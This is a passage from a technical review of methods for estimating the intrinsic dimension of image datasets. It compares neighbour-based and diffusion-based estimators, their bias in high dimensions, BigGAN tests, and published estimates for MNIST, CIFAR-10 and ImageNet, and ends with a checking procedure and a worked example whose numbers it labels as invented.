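| LIDL, computed from a diffusion model | 477.5 | 903.2 |
| Score rank | 529.0 | 937.8 |

Reducing the training set to 50,000 points raised the filtering errors only to 4.2 and 7.5. With 3,072 ambient dimensions, the filtering errors were 4.7 and 5.2, while FLIPD's were 256 and 1,241.

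Part of this gap comes from the choice of network. Osada ran all the diffusion-based methods on the same UNet, a convolutional network designed for images. Kamkari and colleagues used a fully connected network and got an error of only 14.3 from FLIPD on a similar flat mixture in 800 dimensions. Filtering also did slightly worse than FLIPD on three of the flat test sets, including a 900-dimensional one in 3,072 dimensions. Filtering's advantage is largest where d is far below D and the pieces are curved, which is how most researchers picture image data.

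The filter works only if its cut-off falls in a gap between the two groups of eigenvalues. Osada selects the noise level by checking that hardly any eigenvalues lie near the cut-off. This check can pass even when the cut-off lies beyond both groups, so the analyst must also look at the whole spectrum. The check also relies on the network's Hessian, which may differ from that of the true density. Osada acknowledges that a low training loss does not guarantee an accurate Hessian on real data.

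### Manifolds that cross

The theorems for these methods assume a single manifold or separated pieces. Where pieces cross, there is no single tangent space. If two lines cross at right angles in a plane, then near the crossing the scores point towards both lines and span the whole plane. The score-rank method therefore gives a dimension of 0, although LIDL's slope still gives 1.

*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* develops a diffusion-based estimator for such sets and proves that it recovers the number of pieces and the dimension of each as the sample grows without limit. The result requires every piece to be a smooth manifold with positive reach and to account for a fixed share of the data. The pieces must also cross at an angle instead of touching tangentially. Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy these conditions.

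### Choosing the noise level

Analysts often look for a range of noise levels over which the estimate stays constant, just as neighbour methods look for a plateau. Kamkari and colleagues automate this by finding the knee where a plot of FLIPD against noise flattens out. Very low noise is unusable because the learned scores become unstable, while high noise hides detail. In one of their tests, the data formed a circle inside the tube of a doughnut-shaped surface. The estimated dimension at points on the surface was about 2 at low noise and 1 at high noise, when the tube was thinner than the noise.

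Some data have no plateau. For Gaussian data, the denoising loss of a perfect network is the sum over all directions of

σ_i² / (σ_i² + δ²)

This is a soft count of the directions in which the data vary by more than δ. Kamkari and colleagues tested FLIPD on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with three variances of 0.0001, three of 1 and four of 1,000. The estimate levelled off at 7 and again at 4, as the gaps between the variances imply. If each variance is instead 0.7 times the one before, as in the example where local PCA failed, every halving of the noise adds about four dimensions to the estimate, and no value stands out.

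Yeats and colleagues estimated the dimension of cat pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, which works on a compressed version of each picture with 16,384 numbers. The estimate fell from most of 16,384 at low noise to 0 at high noise, so a single figure for these pictures means little without the noise level.

### Estimates in a compressed space

Estimating dimension from compressed pictures raises a separate problem, because compression could change the dimension. Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder to turn a 512-by-512 colour picture, with 786,432 values, into 16,384 numbers, and Kamkari and colleagues ran FLIPD on those numbers. They argue that the dimension should be unchanged because the encoder and decoder are continuous and effectively undo each other, but they leave testing this assumption to later work. Osada relies on the same argument.

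The assumption is doubtful for fine detail. If the encoder gives two slightly different photographs the same 16,384 numbers, the decoder cannot recover both, and the estimate misses the direction in which they differ. Some of the lost detail may be sensor noise, which should not count towards the dimension, but fur and foliage also vary at this scale. The encoder also stretches distances unevenly, so a given δ does not correspond to a fixed amount of pixel noise. The estimate measures the dimension of the compressed pictures, which can't exceed 16,384.

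### The data or the trained model

The choice of network affects FLIPD even more on real images than on artificial data. With fully connected networks, the curves for small images had clear knees at positive values, such as about 130 for MNIST. With UNets, the curves either had no knee or had one at a negative value, an impossible dimension, even though the UNets generated much better pictures. Kamkari and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that convolutional layers remove fine-grained noise well but smooth, large-scale noise less well. They stopped using knees with UNets and set a fixed noise level by hand.

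A model can generate convincing images and still give a useless dimension estimate, because image quality and dimension depend on different properties of the score. A 1% error in the score in every normal direction might be invisible in a generated image, but it shifts FLIPD by about 1% of D.

A more basic reason to think that the estimate partly describes the model is that the training set is finite, and a finite set has dimension zero. If a network learned the exact score of the noisy training set, then at low noise the density at each training image would come almost entirely from that image's own Gaussian. That density would scale as δ to the power −D, and FLIPD would return 0. The estimate is positive only because the network does not fit the training set exactly and smooths over the gaps between images, in a way that depends on its design and training.

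Osada's experiment on memorisation shows this effect. Some pictures generated by a public diffusion model for CIFAR-10 are near-copies of training images. Osada compared them with other generated pictures about equally hard to compress. In random pairs with one picture from each group, the memorised picture had the lower estimated dimension 99.87% of the time. The model had learned something close to an isolated point around each memorised image, although the subject of the photograph could vary in many ways.

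Defenders reply that these estimates track how complex an image looks. Tempczyk and colleagues sorted digits, clothes and faces by LIDL estimate and found that visually busier images had higher estimates. Kamkari and colleagues compared FLIPD with each image's size as a PNG file. PNG compression is lossless, so more detailed images produce larger files. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between FLIPD and file size was 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orderings, compared with −0.01 to 0.41 for local PCA. They conclude that FLIPD is a useful measure of relative complexity even when its absolute value is unreliable.

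The reply supports using the estimates to rank images, but it gives little reason to trust their values. Multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. File size is also an imperfect stand-in for dimension, because random pixel noise makes a PNG larger without adding any variation in the scene. The UNets, which gave impossible dimensions, agreed better with PNG size than the fully connected networks did. On an artificial mixture of pieces with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions, the MLE estimator ranked the points perfectly by Kamkari and colleagues' score, but its average error was 41 dimensions.

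## Why dimension estimates fall short when the true dimension is high

On standard test shapes with more than about ten dimensions, methods based on neighbours usually underestimate the dimension, and collecting more data barely helps. One reason is that even a point's nearest neighbour is far away in a high-dimensional set.

### The distance to the nearest neighbour

If n points are scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, each lands within distance r of the centre with probability r^d, so about n r^d of them do. That number reaches 1 at r = n^(−1/d), so this is the typical distance from the centre to the nearest point. The table gives this distance for 50,000 points and for 1.28 million, the number of training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The last column gives the number of points needed to reduce the distance to a tenth of the radius.

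| True dimension d | Nearest of 50,000 | Nearest of 1.28 million | Points needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 10⁵ |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 10²⁰ |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 10⁴⁰ |

When the true dimension is 40, doubling the sample brings a point's nearest neighbour less than 2% closer. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2020), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, put the practical limit for methods that need small neighbourhoods at about ten dimensions. In tests with 625 to 5,000 points, Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators already performed poorly above six dimensions.

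TwoNN and the MLE estimator use only ratios of distances, so neighbours at 0.76 would serve as well as neighbours at 0.01 if the number of points within r grew as r^d at every scale. Some arguments about the limits set by sample size do not account for this. A well-known bound applies to the correlation integral, an older method that counts the pairs of points closer than r. Its estimate cannot exceed 2 log n / log(diameter / smallest r), which is 7.4 for 5,000 points and a smallest r of a tenth of the diameter. Binnie and colleagues object that the calculation assumes r^d growth all the way up to the diameter, which real shapes do not have. Another argument is that points rarely fall near the centre of a ball, so k must grow exponentially with d. They reject this because the estimators centre each neighbourhood on a data point.

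### How large neighbourhoods lower the estimate

The bias appears because the number of neighbours grows more slowly with radius once a neighbourhood is comparable in size to the whole set. Suppose a point is 0.1 from the end of a line of length 1. A neighbourhood of radius 0.1 covers a length of 0.2, but one of radius 0.2 covers only 0.3, because part of it extends past the end. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the number of neighbours by 1.5 instead of 2, which is the growth expected in dimension 0.58. Because some neighbours are missing, the next one is further away than the model predicts, so the log ratios are too large and the estimate is too low.

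On a line, the edge affects only points near the two ends. In a ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains a share 1 − 0.9^d of the volume, which is 19% at d = 2, 88% at d = 20 and nearly 99% at d = 40. At high d, almost every point is therefore close to the edge, and its neighbours are even further away than the table shows. For a point on the surface of a 40-dimensional ball of radius 1, the nearest of 50,000 others is about 0.9 away. An edge has no effect on the dimension in the limit of small r, but no realistic sample comes near that limit at d = 40.

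Edges explain only part of the shortfall. Binnie and colleagues point out that in high dimensions, points in a ball are distributed almost like points on its surface, so even an excellent estimator will tend to underestimate the dimension. But mistaking the ball for its surface would lower the estimate by only one. The rest of the shortfall comes from the size of the neighbourhoods and also appears on a sphere, which has no edge.

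On a sphere of radius 1, the points at straight-line distance s from a given point form a ring of radius s√(1 − s²/4), where a flat surface would have a ring of radius s. The number of points within s therefore grows more slowly than s^d, and growth slows further as s approaches √2, where the ring is the equator. Most pairs of points on a high-dimensional sphere are about √2 apart. Working out the exact growth rate at the distance of the nearest neighbour gives roughly what TwoNN should return for noiseless, evenly spread points:

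| True dimension of the sphere | TwoNN, 5,000 points | TwoNN, 1.28 million points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 17 | 18.5 |
| 40 | 29 | 33 |
| 100 | 54 | 65 |

At d = 40, a sample 256 times as large recovers only about four of the eleven missing dimensions.

The size of the shortfall depends on the shape, and some shapes have none. Binnie and colleagues tested estimators on the set of all rotations of n-dimensional space, which has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, and often found overestimates. With 2,500 points from the rotations of four-dimensional space, the MLE estimate settled above the true value of 6 as k grew, whereas for a six-dimensional sphere it settled below 6. They also describe a family of shapes, each the product of a sphere and an interval, in which the share of points near the edge stays the same as d grows. Crowding at the edge is therefore avoidable, but the spherical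 part would still produce a shortfall.

### A controlled test

Schulte and Rügamer measured the bias by applying TwoNN and the MLE estimator with k = 20 to points sampled uniformly from a ball, using 20 datasets of 5,000 points for each of a range of true dimensions. Both estimators gave values that were too low, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. Other choices of k did not remove the bias. They argue that the problem looked mild in earlier demonstrations because those used low dimensions.

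A second test fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the ambient dimension. The estimates were still too low but hardly changed, as expected without noise. The calculation for spheres suggests the size of the error. With 5,000 points on a 50-dimensional sphere, TwoNN should return about 34, and the MLE estimator slightly less because it uses neighbours out to the twentieth. The difficulty therefore comes from the high intrinsic dimension rather than the number of pixels. Without noise, the dimension of a set of megapixel images with five degrees of freedom would be easier to estimate than that of a set of thumbnails with 50.

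Local PCA does no better. Binnie and colleagues applied it to 5,000 points from a 70-dimensional cube, using neighbourhoods of 80 points and eight rules for deciding which eigenvalues count as large. The estimates ranged from 1 to 55.

### What any estimator can achieve

These failures might be specific to particular methods. In *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016) study how well any method could do. They use the minimax risk, which is the lowest worst-case probability of returning the wrong dimension that any estimator can achieve across the allowed distributions. They allow any manifold that fits in a fixed cube and has a reach above some minimum τ, with extra conditions if it has an edge. The samples must be independent and free of noise, and the density must stay below a fixed limit.

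Under these assumptions the risk falls very fast as n grows. Leaving out constants, it lies between n^(−2n) and n^(−n/(D − 1)), where D is the ambient dimension. One reason is that the dimension is a whole number, so a nearly correct estimate can be rounded to the exact value. Another is that, without noise, a manifold has zero volume inside one of higher dimension, so large samples from the two look very different.

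The upper limit comes from an explicit estimator, which finds the shortest path through every sample point, raises the length of each step to the power d, and adds up the results. If the data are d-dimensional, the total stays below a fixed threshold however many points there are. For a curve with d = 1, the total is the length of the path, which cannot be longer than the curve. If the true dimension is a larger number d′, each of the n steps is about n^(−1/d′) long, so the total grows as n^(1 − d/d′) and eventually passes the threshold. The estimate is the smallest d for which the total stays below the threshold.

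This growth is fast in low dimensions and very slow in high ones. Ten times as many points make the total 3.2 times as large when the test is for a curve and the data form a surface, but only 1.12 times as large when the test is for 20 dimensions and the data have 21. Kim and colleagues themselves doubt that the estimator would work well in practice, because its threshold has to allow for the worst case. Bergam (2024) adds in *On Manifold Dimension Estimation* that finding the shortest path is presumably infeasible for large samples.

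The constants also matter more than the rate. The full upper limit on the probability of error includes a factor of τ^(−D(D − 1)n) when τ is below 1. With D = 10, τ = 0.5, and the remaining constant set to 1, the limit falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10²⁴⁴. For smaller samples it guarantees nothing, although accurate estimates may not require that many points.

The lower limit comes from constructing a curve that zigzags through a square and passes through every sample point, so that the sample could have come from either the curve or the square. A smaller reach τ permits tighter zigzags. The lower limit falls only exponentially with n until n exceeds roughly 1/τ² (10,000 points for τ = 0.01). Because the construction compares a curve with a surface, it doesn't measure how much harder the problem becomes in high dimensions. No one has yet proved that every method needs a sample size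 exponential in d.

For one method based on neighbour distances, Bergam reviews a guarantee that requires a sample size proportional to k²c^(2d), where c is a constant. If c is 2, each extra dimension quadruples the required sample. This is consistent with the very fast rates, because the chance of error can fall very quickly once the sample is large enough, even if the required size grows exponentially with d.

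The difficulty depends heavily on the assumptions. If the data lie in a flat subspace, ordinary PCA needs only about d log d points, according to Erba and colleagues. Noise makes estimation harder. In a model that Koltchinskii studied in 2000, each point carries noise in every ambient direction, and the best achievable risk falls only as q^n for some q below 1. Bergam explains that even this result requires knowing the noise distribution. Image data are probably both curved and noisy, and nobody knows the reach.

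### Corrections based on known shapes

One remedy is to measure the bias on shapes of known dimension and correct for it. L2N2 does this by calibrating on Gaussian samples. The MiND_KL method compares the observed distances with those in random samples from balls of each dimension and picks the dimension that matches best. DANCo uses spheres and also compares the angles between neighbours. IDEA instead repeats the estimate on subsamples of the data of different sizes, fits a curve to the results and takes the level at which the curve flattens out.

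DANCo did very well on the high-dimensional shapes in Binnie and colleagues' tests, as did ESS, which compares the angles in small simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) with those expected in a ball. But those high-dimensional shapes were all topologically balls or spheres, and no method was satisfactory on the curved ones with more than six dimensions. Like L2N2's calibration, these corrections can make estimates less accurate when the data do not resemble the reference shape. For example, the correlation integral is already accurate on sets of rotations, so the usual correction would make it worse.

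### Using all the distances

Erba and colleagues avoid the need for close neighbours by using distances of every size. Their method subtracts the average from the data and rescales every point to length 1. For each distance r, it then computes the share of pairs closer than r, and it fits the formula for a sphere to the resulting curve.

The method works because distances between random points on a high-dimensional sphere cluster around √2, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d), where d is the dimension. The standard deviation falls from 0.22 at d = 10 to 0.07 at d = 100, so measuring it gives an estimate of d. A hundred points provide 4,950 distances, which is enough to measure it well. On flat cubes with 5 to 1,000 dimensions, the method's average error with 100 points was about 1%, even when there were fewer points than dimensions.

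This approach assumes that the data spread equally in all directions. If some directions vary more than others, the distances vary as much as they would on a lower-dimensional sphere. For Gaussian data, the estimate should be close to the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For data with a hundred directions, each with 0.7 times the variance of the one before, the estimate would be about 6 or 7.

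The method also fails on strongly curved data because it treats the whole dataset as flat. Erba and colleagues therefore apply it to neighbourhoods of varying size, each of which needs at least about 20 points. They tested this version on 4,000 synthetic pictures of blobs, where each blob had five degrees of freedom. It worked well for one blob, but for three blobs, where the true dimension is 15, the estimates at different pictures spanned a range of more than ten dimensions. They tentatively suggest taking the lowest estimate, since curvature raises the others.

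### Borrowing structure from a trained network

Flows and diffusion models can also estimate dimension when points have few near neighbours. In a 200-dimensional ball, the nearest of 500,000 points to the centre is 0.94 of the radius away, yet Osada's filtering method had an average error of only a few dimensions on mixtures that included 200-dimensional pieces. The network must have filled the gaps between samples with a surface of its own. This helps if the network's design suits the data, but otherwise the estimate describes the wrong surface. These methods can also underestimate the dimension, as LIDL did when Horvat and Pfister ran it on 1,000 points from a 200-dimensional sphere. Binnie and colleagues left these methods out of their benchmark, so it doesn't compare them directly with DANCo or ESS.

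### Estimates as lower bounds

Schulte and Rügamer note that papers often tell readers to treat an estimate as a lower bound because of this bias. This is sound advice for clean samples from a ball or a sphere, but it fails when something else, such as pixel noise, pushes the estimate up. Binnie and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 significantly altered some estimates when the ambient dimension was well above the intrinsic one. A TwoNN estimate of 29 from 5,000 images could come from a clean 40-dimensional sphere or a noisy ten-dimensional surface.

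Chance can also push an estimate up. One method infers the dimension d from the total length of the links between neighbouring points, which grows with the number of points n as n to the power 1 − 1/d. At d = 70 that exponent is 0.986, and measuring it as 0.991 raises the estimate to about 111.

Even a valid lower bound is of limited use for comparing datasets, because the shortfall depends on the sample size and the shape as well as on d. For samples of 5,000 and 1.28 million points from the same 100-dimensional sphere, TwoNN would give estimates of about 54 and 65. Comparing equal numbers of images removes the difference due to sample size, but not the one due to shape. Schulte and Rügamer raise the same objection to comparisons between the layers of a neural network, which make sense only if the bias is consistent across layers.

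## Testing an estimate on images

Researchers test dimension estimators on images that a computer generates from a known number of inputs. They can't check an estimate for photographs against a known answer, because nobody can list all the ways in which photographs vary.

### A ceiling on the dimension

Pope, Zhu and colleagues devised the best-known test of this kind in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns 128 random numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. If all but 10 of the numbers are fixed at zero, the set of pictures it makes for one class has at most 10 dimensions. This is because the network is a chain of linear maps and simple nonlinear functions, none of which can raise the dimension of a set.

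For pictures of basenji dogs, the MLE estimate settled near 10 as the sample grew, although it depended on k, the number of neighbours. For several other classes, including coffee, the estimate stayed below 10 at every k. Pope and colleagues suggest that the coffee pictures do not vary in all ten directions. They may be right, but an estimator that was too low would give the same result. Ten is only an upper bound on the true dimension, so the test can reveal overestimates but cannot rule out underestimates.

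They also varied the number of free inputs, using 10,000 basenji pictures each time.

| Free inputs | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

With 8 free inputs, the intrinsic dimension can be at most 8, so every estimate in the table from k = 5 upwards is too high.

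The estimate stays the same when the number of free inputs rises from 64 to 128. The usual underestimation in high dimensions does not fully explain this, since TwoNN should give estimates of about 41 and 66 for 10,000 points on spheres of 64 and 128 dimensions. More probably, the extra inputs hardly change the image. Generators can lose dimensions internally. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) found that the estimated dimension fell from layer to layer inside part of StyleGAN2. The same method might give a tighter upper bound for BigGAN than the input count, but its estimates depend on a threshold that the analyst chooses.

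### Why the estimates rise with k

Pope and colleagues attribute the rise with k to a bias that grows with the neighbourhood, but correcting twice for a different bias would explain their numbers better. Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the MLE formula removes its upward bias, and so does averaging the inverses of the local estimates. Doing both makes the result too low by a factor of (k − 2)/(k − 1), which rises from 1/2 at k = 3 to 3/4 at k = 5, 8/9 at k = 10 and 18/19 at k = 20.

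Pope and colleagues' printed formula includes only the averaging of inverses, but dividing their results by these factors removes nearly all of the rise. For 8 free inputs, the four estimates become 12.2, 12.4, 12.5 and 12.5. If their program did make both corrections, the MLE estimator really gives about 12 for a set of at most 8 dimensions, and its success with 10 free inputs came partly from two errors cancelling.

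Their results for TwoNN fit this account. TwoNN, which is close to the MLE estimator at k = 2, severely overestimated the dimension of the pictures with 10 free inputs. Moving edges are a plausible cause, since they can double an estimate based on pixel distances. GeoMLE, which combines MLE estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes, was also far too high, while a method based on shortest paths between neighbours was far too low. All three methods had worked on low-dimensional cubes.

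Pope and colleagues took these failures as a reason to rely on the MLE estimator. But if they chose an estimator because it gave the expected answer on a test, that test is not independent evidence that the estimator works.

### From ten dimensions to a hundred

An estimator that works at 10 dimensions can give far too low an answer at 100. Stanczuk and colleagues ran the MLE estimator on synthetic images of squares and blurred blobs, whose dimension is known exactly. It gave between 8.2 and 8.9 when the true dimension was 10, but only 34 to 40 when it was 100. An estimate in the thirties could therefore come from a set with three times as many dimensions.

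Pope and colleagues added random noise from a 256-dimensional cube to the photographs in CIFAR-10, which gave the set at least 256 dimensions. The estimate rose only from 13 to 19.7 at k = 3 and from 21 to 27.6 at k = 5. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, it reached only 136 and 197. Pope and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the shortage of samples and the much larger variation in the photographs themselves. Whatever the cause, photographs could contain hundreds of weak directions of variation without much effect on the estimate.

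They also tested whether the estimates track known increases in dimension, by applying up to four kinds of transformation, such as scaling and rotation, to pictures of printed characters. At k = 5, the estimates were 3.2, 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 for zero to four transformations. The estimates correctly rise with each transformation, but the last one added only 0.6 when it should have added at least 1.

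Generated pictures may also be easier to measure than photographs because they are smoother. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared real images with versions regenerated by two Stable Diffusion models. In the models' compressed space, the regenerated versions varied less and had a lower effective dimensionality. Those models are not GANs, so this is only indirect evidence about BigGAN.

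Cameras also add sensor noise, which a generator does not have to reproduce. In *3L-D* (2026), a dataset of the same scenes at decreasing light levels, noise raised the estimated dimension even as it destroyed image content.

Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) use the same construction in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*. Because the dimension of natural images is hard to estimate directly, they generated two sets of BigGAN images, one with 10 free inputs and one with 100, and treated these numbers as the dimensions of the sets. The basenji results make the figure of 100 doubtful, although the 100-input set probably does vary in more ways than the 10-input set.

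### Published estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Pope and colleagues' estimates for real datasets are the usual point of reference. The table gives their figures and, in brackets, the values after undoing the suspected double correction.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 (14) | 11 (15) | 12 (14) | 13 (14) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (26) | 21 (28) | 25 (28) | 26 (27) |
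| ImageNet | 26 (52) | 38 (51) | 43 (48) | 43 (45) |

The published ranges are therefore 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. After the adjustment, the estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 hardly depend on k, and the estimate for ImageNet falls as k grows, as the estimate for a high-dimensional sphere does. Stanczuk and colleagues' MLE estimates for MNIST, 14.1 at k = 5 and 13.3 at k = 20, are close to the adjusted values.

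Pope and colleagues' claim that the ranking of datasets is the same at every k holds for these three but not for CelebA, whose celebrity photographs rank below CIFAR-100 at k = 3 and above it at k = 10.

Estimates for ImageNet were much lower when they were made on random pairs of classes, with the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The averages ranged from 15.4 to 21.6 across three small values of k, just over 40% below those for the full dataset. The resolution, the choice of classes and the number of images had all changed at once.

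Sample size probably accounts for less than half of the drop. A pair of ImageNet classes has about 2,600 training images, compared with 1.28 million in the full set. On a 100-dimensional sphere, the same reduction in sample size would lower a TwoNN estimate by about a fifth.

CIFAR-10 pictures are already 32 by 32 pixels, so taking pairs of classes changed only the classes and the sample size. The estimates, 11.4 to 18.3, were about an eighth lower than for the whole dataset. The estimates for MNIST hardly changed. Resolution therefore probably caused much of the drop for ImageNet, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also more varied than CIFAR-10's ten, so the comparison doesn't prove this. A cleaner experiment would shrink every ImageNet picture first, then take random subsets, and then restrict the classes.

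Other groups' estimates differ even when they use the same estimator. Using TwoNN, Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 as 11. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports about 26 for the dataset's bird images and about the same for its cat images. Huang, Chen and Chung discarded the largest distance ratios, as TwoNN's inventors recommend. If Pope and colleagues did not, a few near-duplicate images could explain the gap.

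Huang and colleagues' TwoNN estimates for ImageNet were 31 for koalas and 36 for butterflies. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a TwoNN estimate of about 45 for 224-by-224-pixel photographs from LSUN, a dataset of scenes such as bedrooms. The participation ratio of the same photographs was only about 20, because it gives little weight to directions with small variance.

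### Disagreement over the digit 1

The handwritten 1s in MNIST are among the simplest images that researchers commonly measure, yet *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* reports estimates of their intrinsic dimension ranging from 7.9 to 84.7. Stanczuk and colleagues' diffusion method gives 66.

| Method | What it uses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TLE | Distances among an image's neighbours as well as to them | 7.92 |
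| MADA | Distances to two neighbours, one twice as far down the list | 8.67 |
| MLE | Distances to k neighbours | 8.97 |
| Wasserstein | How fast random subsets grow alike as they get larger | 9.49 |
| DANCo | Distances and angles, compared with simulated data | 9.98 |
| TwoNN | Distances to two nearest neighbours | 12.98 |
| Local PCA | Eigenvalues above 5% of the largest | 15.41 |
| Score rank | Directions in which a diffusion model's score is weak | 66 |
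| CA-PCA | Whole spectrum, corrected for curvature | 84.66 |

The survey's DANCo figure comes from earlier work that used a modified version of the method. The survey's own runs of DANCo on real datasets gave estimates far higher than expected, often close to the ambient dimension.

The lowest estimates mostly reflect large changes such as slant and stroke thickness, which determine how far apart two 1s are. TwoNN's estimate may be higher because it uses smaller neighbourhoods, where weaker variation matters more, or because moving edges inflate it. Local PCA also counts directions in which the data vary only because the manifold curves. CA-PCA's estimate is the easiest to discount because its curvature correction fails when edges move.

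The estimate of 66 is harder to dismiss. Stanczuk and colleagues trained their network down to a noise level of 0.009 per pixel, so it could detect directions in which only a few pixels along a stroke vary slightly. Such changes hardly affect the distance between neighbours, so the diffusion and neighbour methods may measure variation at different scales. But Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest estimate among many images, whereas the other methods average. An error in the network could also add directions that do not exist.

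Their estimates for the other digits run from 100 for the 7 to 152 for the 9. As a check, they trained autoencoders on MNIST with bottlenecks of different widths. The reconstruction error levelled off at a width near 152, but was still falling steeply at 14 and 38, the MLE and local PCA estimates. They conclude that MLE estimates, including Pope and colleagues', are too low.

The check shows that 14 numbers were not enough for these autoencoders. It is weaker evidence that the dimension is 152, because the elbow depends on the network as well as the data. Stanczuk and colleagues also built the autoencoders from parts of the kind of network used in the diffusion model, so the two methods may share errors.

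Kamkari and colleagues' FLIPD estimate for MNIST is similar, at about 130. Their tests on data of known dimension add to the doubt about the score-rank method, which, with its original settings, consistently gave estimates close to the ambient dimension.

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife, 2025) also found that score-rank estimates were much larger than those from MLE and local PCA, in this case for pictures of radio galaxies. The paper suggests that neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions, and that noise in the pictures may explain why the estimates exceed those for ordinary photographs.

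Preparing the images differently can change an estimate as much as changing the method. Huang and colleagues gave every koala picture the same average brightness and contrast. This cannot add a direction of variation and may remove two, yet the DANCo estimate rose from 24.9 to 72.2. The estimate from a variant that ignores the average angle between neighbours rose from 45.0 to 70.0.

The effect also appeared in 70-dimensional Gaussian data. Multiplying each point by its own random factor, which leaves the dimension unchanged, lowered the DANCo estimate from 71.9 to 22.8. Points with small factors lie near the centre and become neighbours of many others, which distorts the angles DANCo uses. Differences in contrast between photographs could lower the estimate in the same way.

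None of this establishes the true dimension of the 1s. Even a complete set of controls for a program that draws 1s would give only the dimension of the program's output, which might leave out some of the variation in real handwriting.

### A procedure for checking an estimate

Since no single test is decisive, an analyst has to find out how much the answer depends on the choices made along the way:

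1. Fix the resolution, the preprocessing and the measure of distance, and remove duplicates. Decide whether small changes such as sensor noise should count.
2. Set limits for failure before looking at any estimates. Adly's rule of drawing no conclusions above a 50% error is one example, though a stricter limit would often be sensible.
3. Repeat the estimate on random subsets of increasing size. To save time on the largest, follow Pope and colleagues in computing local estimates at a random sample of images while searching the whole set for their neighbours.
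4. Vary k for neighbour methods and the noise level for diffusion methods, and keep the whole curve.
5. Compare methods that use different information, such as distances, local flat fits and a trained network. TwoNN and MLE agree too easily to count as two independent checks.
6. Run each method on synthetic data of known dimension with the same number of points, the same ambient dimension and comparable noise.
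7. Report a range, along with the methods that failed.

The survey chooses k automatically by finding three consecutive values at which the estimate changes least. A stable estimate can still be wrong. For 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, the rule gave MLE estimates that averaged 13.5 and varied by only about 0.1 from sample to sample.

The synthetic data should include more than spheres, because *HomID* (2025) identifies shapes that stretch unequally in different directions as a neglected cause of failure. Rendered pictures are also useful because they contain edges and shading. *PCAE* (2026) uses 3DShapes, a set of 480,000 pictures made from six factors. One factor, the type of object, is a choice among a few shapes and adds no dimension, so the number of factors is again only an upper bound on the dimension.

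Artificial test data should have the same amount of noise as the images, relative to the distance between neighbours. Huang and colleagues measure this relative noise as the typical distance between two noisy copies of a point, divided by the distance to the tenth nearest neighbour. When this ratio was 0.4, DANCo's average error on 24 artificial manifolds rose to 28%, from 7% without noise.

### A worked example

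Suppose an analyst has 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, so D = 3,072. All the measurements on these photographs are invented. The analyst decides in advance to reject a method if its lowest estimate in a sweep is more than 20% below its highest, or if its error on spheres exceeds 25%.

| Method | What varies | Invented estimates | Passes the sweep? |
|---|---|---|---|
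| TwoNN | 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 images | 26.0, 26.5, 27.0 | Yes |
| MLE | k = 5, 20 and 100 | 27, 25, 22 | Yes |
| Local PCA | k = 50, 100 and 200 | 16, 24, 33 | No |
| FLIPD | Noise of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 per value | 140, 80, 45 | No |

The TwoNN estimate could still be far too low, even though quadrupling the sample raises it by only one dimension. Estimates for high-dimensional spheres also rise slowly like this while they are still far below the true dimension. In an actual calculation for spheres, the expected TwoNN estimates from 50,000 noiseless points are about 18, 25, 31 and 42 for true dimensions of 20, 30, 40 and 60. The error is within the limit at 40 dimensions (23%) but exceeds it at 60 (30%). An estimate of 27 would correspond to a sphere of about 34 dimensions.

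The analyst then adds noise to the test sphere, scaled so that its ratio to the neighbour distance matches that of the photographs. Suppose the camera's error is 0.01 per value and the tenth neighbour is typically at a distance of 8. Two noisy copies of one photograph would be about 0.8 apart, a tenth of that distance. On a 34-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the tenth neighbour is only about 0.94 away, so the matching noise is about 0.0012 per coordinate, which raises the TwoNN estimate by about 1%. Using 0.01 on the sphere would put two noisy copies of a point almost as far apart as a point and its tenth neighbour, and the test would fail for a reason that does not apply to the photographs.

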